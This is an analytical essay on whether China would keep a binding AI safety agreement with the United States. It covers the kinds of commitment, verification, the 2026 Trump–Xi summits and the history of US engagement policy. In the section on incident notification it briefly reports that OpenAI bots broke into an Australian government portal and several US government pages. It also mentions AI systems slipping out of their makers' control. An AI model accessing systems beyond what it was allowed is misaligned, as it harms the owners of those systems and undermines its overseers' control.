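# Would China keep a binding international agreement on AI safety?

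## What a binding agreement would require, and what the two governments agreed in 2026

Developers in the United States and China make nearly all the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. As of early December 2026, no known binding agreement between the two countries limits how either builds or uses such models. Officials and researchers in both countries worry about dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks on power and telephone networks, help for terrorists who want biological weapons, and AI systems that their makers can no longer control. China would have to join any treaty against those dangers and stay in it for years, through crises and changes of leader.

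People who study China disagree about whether it would stay in a binding AI agreement. Washington's dominant policy from the 1990s to the mid-2010s was engagement, which American officials hoped would draw China into a US-led order through trade, shared institutions and regular dialogue. Many people now expect Beijing to sign agreements and then break them. Others think China could be a lasting party to an AI agreement, and some think the terms matter more than who signs. Because no AI treaty exists, most of the evidence comes from China's conduct in trade, security and the environment. The same doubts apply to the United States, which would also be a party.

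### Statements, pledges, commitments and treaties

Newspapers use the word "agreed" for commitments of very different strength. The weakest is a leaders' statement, an account of what two leaders said or accepted at a meeting. Each government usually publishes its own version, called a readout, and the two versions don't have to match. In Lima in November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary echoed the sentence the White House published, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement created no legal duty for either country.

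A company pledge commits, at most, the developer that makes it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was easing off as well. Either man could reverse course without breaking any promise between states, and no Chinese firm is obliged to reciprocate.

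Governments make a political commitment when they agree to a text about what each will do but do not intend it to be legally binding. Memoranda of understanding are often political commitments. A state that breaks a political commitment loses credibility and may face retaliation, but it has not broken international law.

A treaty is legally binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title, and requires the parties to perform it in good faith. American usage is narrower, because under the US Constitution a "treaty" needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents also make executive agreements that bind the country internationally without that vote. The question of whether China would keep a binding agreement covers any commitment between states that creates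 obligations under international law, including both treaties in the American sense and these executive agreements.

Many arms control treaties are legally binding but let a party leave lawfully. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires a departing state to give three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk. A state could therefore leave an AI treaty with a similar clause within a year without violating it.

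### Three tests of durability

A durable signatory is a state that keeps complying when compliance becomes burdensome, when relations with the other parties worsen, and when its leaders change. A state can pass one of these tests and fail another.

The first consideration is what a government gives up by complying, because compliance means only conduct that meets the obligation, whatever the motive. A government that promises to do what it already intended will comply perfectly, but observers will learn little about it. They learn more from cases in which the government badly wanted to do what the agreement forbade.

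On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The new rules also covered Chinese firms' remote use of such chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Three days later, Xi still met Donald Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing was willing to keep discussing AI during a dispute over chips, but this is only slight evidence of how it would treat a binding agreement if relations worsened, because talks are easy to continue and China had no obligation it could break.

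The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials ran the talks without the support of institutions that had both technical skill and authority over AI. China has not faced a comparable test. Xi has led the country since 2012, so no successor has yet inherited an understanding on AI. Trump told Xi in November that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, records as a sign of warmth. The remark also suggests an understanding that depends on both men staying in power, which might fail the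 third test.

A treaty's design affects how hard these tests are. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, mainly by detecting violations. Inspectors can do some of this, and a state can do some without anyone's permission by using its own satellites and signals collection, known as national technical means. Enforcement is the response to a detected violation, through rulings, retaliation, sanctions, withdrawal or force. A self-enforcing agreement needs less enforcement because each party would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Agreements are hardest to sustain when they reward breakout, a rush to acquire the forbidden capability, openly or in secret, before the other parties can respond.

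### What China might have to accept

Officials and outside researchers have discussed at least four kinds of obligation for AI. Roughly from least to most constraining for China, they are incident notification, testing before release, limits on military use and caps on training. The order could change depending on how strict each rule is.

Under a duty of incident notification, each government would tell the other when an AI system had done something dangerous or was about to. China could still build and release whatever it liked. It would give up some secrecy, since a report about a runaway system also reveals what the system can do and which networks it got into. Much would depend on how the agreement defined an incident, because a government that decides for itself what counts could comply without reporting anything. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine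 Veja, mentions OpenAI bots that broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages. Neither government has said publicly whether the US would have to notify China of an event like that, with no Chinese victim.

A requirement to test models before release would apply to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time. The mildest version would have the two sides compare testing methods. A stricter one would require each state to test its own developers' models and block the release of any that failed, and the strictest would also require it to share the results with the other side. China would have to accept delays and disclosure, and it would need an agency with the power to stop a launch. Asia Society finds that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

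The United States is not much better prepared. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Asia Society notes that participation is voluntary and that the benchmark for deciding which models qualify is classified, because the threshold could reveal secrets about cyber operations. The US government seems unlikely to share the test results with Beijing when it won't disclose the threshold to its own public.

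Limits on military use vary the most in how much China would have to give up. A rule that a person must order the start of a war would require it to give up almost nothing, since no general staff is known to want a machine to do it. A rule about individual targeting decisions, or about how much time an officer must have to overrule a recommendation, would limit the speed that the People's Liberation Army values. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries.

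A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, would be the most restrictive measure. It would forbid a Chinese developer from building a system it had the chips and money to build. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee argues that Beijing sees agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a chance to leapfrog. A cap would put that chance at risk, but how much would depend on where it was set. If it were higher than the compute used for any existing model, China could draw level with the American leaders at the cap. A cap below what American companies had already used would lock in their lead unless they also gave up the models they had trained above it. Breakout would also bring the largest gain here, because the cap restricts capability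 itself.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May was the first by a US president since 2017. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo made the announcement in answer to a question at a daily briefing, and he named no date, no participants and no subject narrower than the development and governance of AI.

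The White House had published the American list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier. It covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but not AI.

On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade talks from which the AI track grew, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations summary *Trump Wraps China Visit*. That aim is narrower than Guo's and is directed at third parties. So after the first summit the two governments had described different projects, and neither had published a text signed by both. Asia Society, writing after the June order, still found no American statement parallel to China's and took this as an early sign that the two countries' institutions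 were not equally ready.

Beijing had its own reasons to want the talks. Lee traces part of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking ability. She writes that Chinese officials at first treated it as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, then began to worry that US firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom and logistics networks stayed exposed. If she is right, China entered the dialogue out of self-interest, which is a sounder basis for later compliance than goodwill. But China could serve that interest just as well by building a comparable model of its own.

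### Washington, September 2026

The second summit produced the closest thing to a common text. The two negotiating teams had discussed AI beforehand during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these discussions as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of outcomes.

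The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to it, the two countries established a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026". The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage.

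The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is nearly the same sentence. It provides for an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents. The close match suggests that officials negotiated the text line by line.

The two governments left Washington without agreeing on a name for what they meant to discuss. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list has no such item. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement reproduced in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is trivial as policy but matters more for drafting, because a treaty on superintelligence could cover a very different set of systems from a treaty on AI.

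In substance both sides promised to talk and to have a line to talk on. China could keep that promise to the letter without delaying or changing a single model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Officials can write precisely when they want to. The same American fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, has China importing at least 10 million metric tons of US coal in 2027 and the same again in 2028. (The coal is missing from Xinhua's eight items, which shows how far two accounts of one summit can differ even on a number.)

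Bessent later suggested that the talks might cover responses to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump had no plans for a UN-centred system. He said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said that AI is valuable in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

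### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, before the third summit, Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have moved the talks from notification to the mildest form of testing.

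Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Over two days, three people gave different accounts of what the two leaders had agreed on AI.

According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports this along with an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi's remarks on AI contain no commitment by China.

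BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, quotes Trump as telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then conceding that "we didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, neither country has anything to comply with.

The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told the business channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The two differ substantially. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm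 of drones then picks its own targets, the second version permits that, but the first, on a plain reading, forbids it.

VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Udinmwen (2026) observed on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work. The comparison with Lima counts against the idea of steady progress. The 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The 2026 one covers much more but rests on an American minister's television interview, so a future Chinese government could deny that Xi ever accepted it, and a future American government would struggle to prove that he had.

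Trump told the APEC gathering that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and anything meant to "control or stifle" it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that "we have to watch it". The same week, Xi called for coordination on safety. In public, Trump appeared more reluctant than Xi to accept binding limits. But Xi did not propose a treaty in Shenzhen, and he risked little by calling for coordination when the United States had just ruled out regulation. Trump's statement also does not necessarily rule out a bilateral deal without a global regulator.

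### The November session and the Miami summit

In their September texts, the two governments promised another exchange of the SI Dialogue by, or in, November. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known report that officials held a separate session. The Korea Times took the promise to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the governments met their deadline. If they meant a working session of specialists, they appear to have missed it, and both would be responsible. No published rules for the incident channel are known either, though Veja wrote on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the channel's details were due to be settled in the following days.

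Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time later in December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) in Miami. The setting favours a bilateral announcement over a multilateral one, because Washington had reportedly stripped much of the substance from the G20's own agenda by July (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, citing unnamed sources). The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after they meet.

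## American engagement and the expectation that China would join a US-led order

In early 2000 the US Congress had to decide whether to give China permanent normal trading status. American negotiators had already agreed terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members and judges disputes between them, but American exporters would benefit only if Congress granted that status. President Bill Clinton argued for it on 8 March in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000). He said the agreement would open Chinese markets and called it the most significant opportunity to create positive change in China since the 1970s.

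Five years later, in *Whither China* (2005), Robert Zoellick, deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. This became the policy's best-known phrase. Between them, the two men expected that trade would liberalise China's politics, that China would learn to follow rules as a WTO member, and that it would come to accept American leadership. Later arguments about engagement often treat these as a single claim, though one could be right and the others wrong.

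### What Clinton and Zoellick expected

Clinton argued that trade would loosen the Communist Party's hold. The party had controlled people largely through state-run workplaces, which supplied their housing, schools and clinics as well as their wages. Foreign competition would close many of those firms and push workers into private ones, leaving the government with "fewer instruments" for controlling people's lives. People who could run their own businesses would demand a greater say in politics. Clinton expected the internet to help too, and joked that censoring it was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Zoellick said that "closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society" because better-off citizens would press for reform.

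Clinton made a more modest claim about rules, which was that some of China's most important decisions would for the first time come under an international body with binding dispute settlement. He didn't deny the objection that China might break its promises. He answered that other WTO members had also failed to honour the rules, that the United States had just received a ruling it thought plainly wrong, and that disputes would be easier to settle inside a system of 135 nations than outside one. By 2005 Zoellick was complaining of rampant theft of intellectual property and telling China to fully meet its market-opening commitments.

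The expectation that the US would lead is clearest in Zoellick's speech. He said a responsible stakeholder would "work with us to sustain the international system that has enabled its success". Many of the tests he then set for China were American priorities at the time, such as helping to disarm North Korea, taking Iran's nuclear programme seriously, doing something about Darfur and forgiving Iraqi debt.

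An AI treaty would depend mainly on whether China follows international rules. A one-party state can keep a treaty, and China would not have to accept American leadership to keep one that treats both countries alike. Its willingness to accept that leadership would matter more if Washington wrote the rules and asked Beijing to adopt them.

### Campbell and Ratner's verdict, and Johnston's reply

In February 2018 the former US officials Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the policy had not worked. According to ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?*, they said that administrations of both parties had been too confident that they could mould China to America's liking. They also argued that economic liberalisation had not brought political openness and that China had not accepted an American-led security order.

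Others went further. A month earlier the US Trade Representative had stated that the United States "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", as Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) records. Aaron Friedberg of Princeton later blamed Washington for underestimating how resilient, resourceful and ruthless the Chinese Communist Party was, according to The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi admired Campbell and Ratner's self-reflection. In the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?* he wrote that Americans had often believed they could change another country and then felt frustrated, mentioning Egypt, Venezuela and South Vietnam.

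Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, gives the most detailed defence of engagement in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019). He disputes the critics' account of what the policy aimed to do and what it achieved.

Johnston looked at what officials said at the time about the aims of engagement. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told a Senate committee in 1997 that political progress would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Clinton's advisers expected Chinese society to become more liberal, and Johnston thinks surveys of young, urban and internationally connected Chinese largely support that expectation. The advisers were much less sure that the party would respond, and democracy was not their main test of success. MacroPolo (2019), which also reviewed public sources from the Clinton years, likewise concluded that engagement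 had some successes, even if it did not make Beijing a full partner.

Johnston is right that officials hedged, but the critics can quote the same speeches. In March 2000, while trying to win a vote in Congress, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". In the next sentence, he said that China's WTO membership "doesn't guarantee that it will choose political reform". A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years.

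Johnston argues that China could not have joined or rejected "the" liberal order because no single order exists. Different rules and institutions govern territory, trade, arms control, the environment and human rights, and some of them conflict. China strongly supports sovereignty and the United Nations, moderately supports the trade rules, and opposes rules about how governments treat their own citizens.

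Johnston then applies a test that Clinton set in 1997 by listing six areas in which engagement should draw China in: security partnerships, open trade, arms control, coalitions against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. He judges that by 2019 China had become more supportive of existing rules in all of these areas except human rights. He adds that China was an obvious outlier on the law of the sea, which Clinton's list did not include.

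This is a useful corrective, but five out of six is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Johnston compares China with its own position in 1997, which was low in several of these areas. He also counts general support for rules, which a government can increase without keeping a rule that harms its interests. And he says only that engagement was "associated with" the change, so China might have moved as far without it, for its own reasons.

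If he is right that China treats each set of rules differently, its response to an AI agreement would depend on which existing rules the agreement resembled. A text negotiated at the UN that left each government to regulate its own developers would resemble the rules China supports most strongly. Beijing would probably raise the same objection about sovereignty to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres that it raises over human rights.

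### From Bletchley to Woodside, November 2023

By 2022 Campbell and Ratner were senior officials responsible for China policy in the Biden administration, as The National Interest notes. So two of engagement's best-known critics worked in the administration when it took up AI as a diplomatic issue.

Britain, not the United States, was the first to invite China, asking it to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 over the objections of some British politicians. China signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration along with the United States and 26 other countries. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier models but accepted no limits on building such models. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a review for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and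 Bachman (2025) treat China's signature as an early sign that it was willing to engage on AI safety.

That same month China declined to sign a US-proposed declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 55 countries endorsed. It gave no public reason. Camp and Bachman suggest that China may have been reluctant to limit its military options. China may also have disliked signing a text that Washington had drafted. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

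Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". According to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics. In the same commentary, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, advised Washington not to aim primarily for binding agreements. He thought each country's domestic regulations would do more to make AI safe than any agreement between them, and that officials should start by learning how the other side's rules worked.

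His colleague Isaac Kardon describes a long pattern in which China withholds military contacts to show displeasure and later offers their return as a concession. Beijing suspended such contacts in August 2022, and the two presidents also agreed at Woodside to resume them. China could treat a channel for AI incidents the same way, and it has tended to stop answering in the kind of crisis when the channel would be most useful.

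### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not seeking particular deliverables, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). The article described the leaders of the American delegation as mid-tier.

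US officials also limited the agenda. In *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Martina and Hunnicutt of Reuters report one official saying that the United States wanted no technical collaboration and that its "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies included the export controls, which were Beijing's main grievance about AI. A second official hoped to find out whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries".

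Both governments published accounts afterwards. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its account on WeChat, and Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* gives it in Chinese and English. The two accounts agree closely on who attended.

| | United States | China |
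|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting technology envoy at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration; National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
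| Points raised | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; building global consensus; misuse of AI, including by China | A leading role for the UN; global standards with wide acceptance; objection to US restrictions on Chinese AI |

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported. The Biden administration did not hold another one.

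Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, gives the best-known account of what went wrong in the dialogue. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the United States sent leading technical experts who set out the areas of greatest shared risk, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to get American technology and catch up.

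The record partly supports this. A diplomat chaired the Chinese side, and the Chinese government says it took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. But both governments say the delegation also included China's science ministry, its industry ministry and the agency that writes most of its AI rules. McGuire's description is closer to what reporters were told to expect on the eve of the talks, when only the Foreign Ministry and the planning commission were named.

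The lists are not conclusive, because a ministry of science can send an administrator who has never tested a model. Neither government has published the names of the people below the chairs. McGuire was well placed to hear who had spoken and about what, but he also wants tighter export controls, and an account in which China cares only about chips helps his case.

McGuire's description of the American team also needs checking. Chhabra and Center were specialists in technology policy, which is different from technical expertise in AI, and Asia Society's criticism of how the talks were staffed is hard to reconcile with his account.

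The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, but the Associated Press noted, in a report carried by PBS, that the White House did not say what kind of misuse it meant. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, predictably presented China as the side acting responsibly. It quoted observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for holding back cooperation. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, was more neutral, arguing that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the state of the wider relationship.

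Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, offers a different explanation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and says it lacked diplomatic preparation. The Americans came expecting to discuss dangerous models, he says, while the Chinese wanted to discuss all of AI policy, including chips. The meeting might have gone better with more preparation.

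China probably had more than one reason for going. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence through international discussions and to look like a responsible power. Neither motive is sinister or conflicts with wanting the chip controls lifted. McGuire needs evidence that China would have refused to discuss safety even after thorough preparation, and a single meeting can't provide that.

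### Lima, November 2024

Little happened immediately after Geneva. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI safety with Xi in Beijing at the end of August. At the UN, China had already co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in March 2024, and the United States had supported a Chinese one in July on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that military AI required prudence.

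The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, and American officials had since pressed China and Russia to match it. So China changed its position in Lima, while the United States made no new concession. A reporter told Sullivan that China had refused a few months earlier to join a text from Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speculate about Beijing's reasoning and said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

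The Lima meeting is evidence against the strongest version of McGuire's reading, in which Beijing sees AI safety purely as a way to get chips. Xi complained about export controls there too, and Biden defended them, but China still accepted the nuclear language. If Beijing had only wanted chips, it would have had little reason to agree to anything when Biden wasn't offering them.

The concession was small, though, since Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. McGuire calls the statement sensible and important but doubts that it can serve as a template, because he sees no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's claim about military decisions after the Shenzhen summit would be a counterexample if Beijing confirmed it in writing.

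Reporters also asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry the understanding forward. "No, obviously not," he replied. The Biden administration had nine weeks left in office and could not guarantee the American commitment after that.

### Integration or managed rivalry

Some of this diplomacy resembles the older policy. Officials brought China into shared declarations and hoped that agreement on simple principles would lead to agreement on harder ones. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," Sullivan said of Lima. Unofficial talks took a similar approach. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, and the participants have compiled a glossary so that Chinese and American negotiators mean the same thing by the same word. These efforts all rely on the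 assumption that repeated contact can shape what a government regards as normal, a weaker version of the idea that countries learn the rules of an order by joining it.

But Washington no longer held the other two expectations. No American official suggested that talking about AI would liberalise Chinese politics. Nor did Washington require China to accept American leadership as a condition of the talks, although it did promote its own texts on military AI and at the UN. The Biden administration said it aimed to keep competition from turning into conflict, and it kept tightening chip controls while it talked. That combination was easier to defend for officials who expected a long rivalry than for any who expected China to become a partner.

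The analogies have also changed. In 2005 Zoellick said the Cold War comparison did not apply to China, because American policy had been to contain the Soviet Union but to draw China out. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, now makes that comparison. He says in the Brookings podcast that Washington and Moscow sometimes managed to discuss their most serious security interests, and that AI will have to be handled the same way. He describes the setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

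Zoellick warned that relationships built only on a coincidence of interests have shallow roots. If he was right, an AI agreement based on shared fear of terrorists and runaway systems would last only as long as both governments stayed afraid. But the United States and China never developed the relationship based on shared values that he had in mind, so any AI agreement between them will have to rest on interests.

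The AI talks therefore relied on dialogue, as engagement had, but the officials involved had mostly stopped expecting that it would bring China into a US-led order. People who argue that the talks were bound to fail because engagement failed overlook this change. Whether dialogue teaches China to keep rules is still a fair question, since one session in Geneva was too little to answer it.

### What the talks show about Chinese commitments

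As far as anyone can tell, China did what it promised in these exchanges. It agreed to talks at Woodside and attended them in Geneva, and it has not publicly gone back on the Bletchley Declaration or the Lima statement. This is weak evidence that it would keep a binding agreement, because none of these texts required China to give up anything it wanted to do. Outsiders also cannot verify compliance with the Lima statement, which provided for no inspections and no exchange of information about how either country's nuclear command works.

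The absence of anything stronger is not evidence of Chinese bad faith, because American officials ruled out deliverables before the Geneva talks, refused to discuss export controls, and never proposed a binding text. Sheehan's advice to begin with best practices was sensible in 2023, when both governments were still working out how to regulate AI at home, but it also meant that nobody found out how China would respond to a binding obligation.

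China's refusals may be more informative than its signatures. It turned down the American declaration on military AI, even though the declaration was not binding and had no inspectors. A government that signs anything and ignores it later would have had no reason to refuse. Beijing seems to have wanted to avoid even the political damage of being quoted against itself. This is some evidence that China takes the wording of commitments seriously before it makes them, but a government that wanted to keep its military options open would also have refused.

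## The view that China would sign and not comply

David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, said on Fox News in September 2026 that nobody could check whether China was keeping an AI commitment. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Many people in Washington share his conclusion for different reasons. Some expect Beijing to refuse any real limit while it still hopes to catch up with the United States, and others expect it to sign and then cheat. Some add that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, because American courts and companies would enforce it, or that Beijing uses safety talks to get American technology.

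Together these claims make a serious case that China would sign and not comply. Leadership in AI may be worth more to Beijing than anything another country could offer in return for complying, and a secret training run is probably harder to detect than a missile silo. A Chinese company that broke the rules would also have less to fear from prosecutors, reporters and its own staff than an American one would. It would mainly have to worry about the Communist Party, which might have ordered the violation.

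The claim that China would sign and not comply needs different evidence from the claim that it would refuse to sign. A government that plans to cheat should be keen to sign, and one that refuses presumably expects the obligation to burden it.

### Refusing limits while China is behind

McGuire blames Beijing for the failure of the Geneva talks and thinks it worries much more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. Before the May 2026 summit, he estimated that China was about eight months behind and thought it extremely unlikely to accept limits on its ability to catch up. He says Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some of them think the Soviet Union hastened its decline by making concessions to Washington. He also thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis made American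 and Soviet leaders serious about nuclear agreements, and China has never been through anything like it.

At least one person in Beijing talks this way. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls reminding a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow built up nuclear coordination after the crisis. The counterpart replied that this had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

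China's conduct in September also fits this view. Chinese state media denounced Dario Amodei's call for a global slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI development, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes the government's view similarly in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In November, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI that warned of a threat to human survival, but even that essay did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*.

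Amodei's proposal was a poor test, however, because he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies and supported blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Almost any government in second place would have turned that down. Trump rejected the slowdown too. So there is good evidence that Beijing will not agree to stay behind, but much less evidence of how it would respond to limits that let it catch up.

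### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire doesn't think China will refuse forever, and he sees three ways to change its mind. The US could loosen export controls and hope that a stronger China behaves well, wait for an AI emergency as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, or apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers. This would mean closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent American chips, and stopping them from using American technology to make their own. The two countries would still hold talks, limited to AI safety. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

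McGuire argues that if the lead were that wide, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and would negotiate to get even modest limits on it. Beijing would also be far more likely to comply, because it would fear that the United States, with its better models, would catch it cheating and retaliate.

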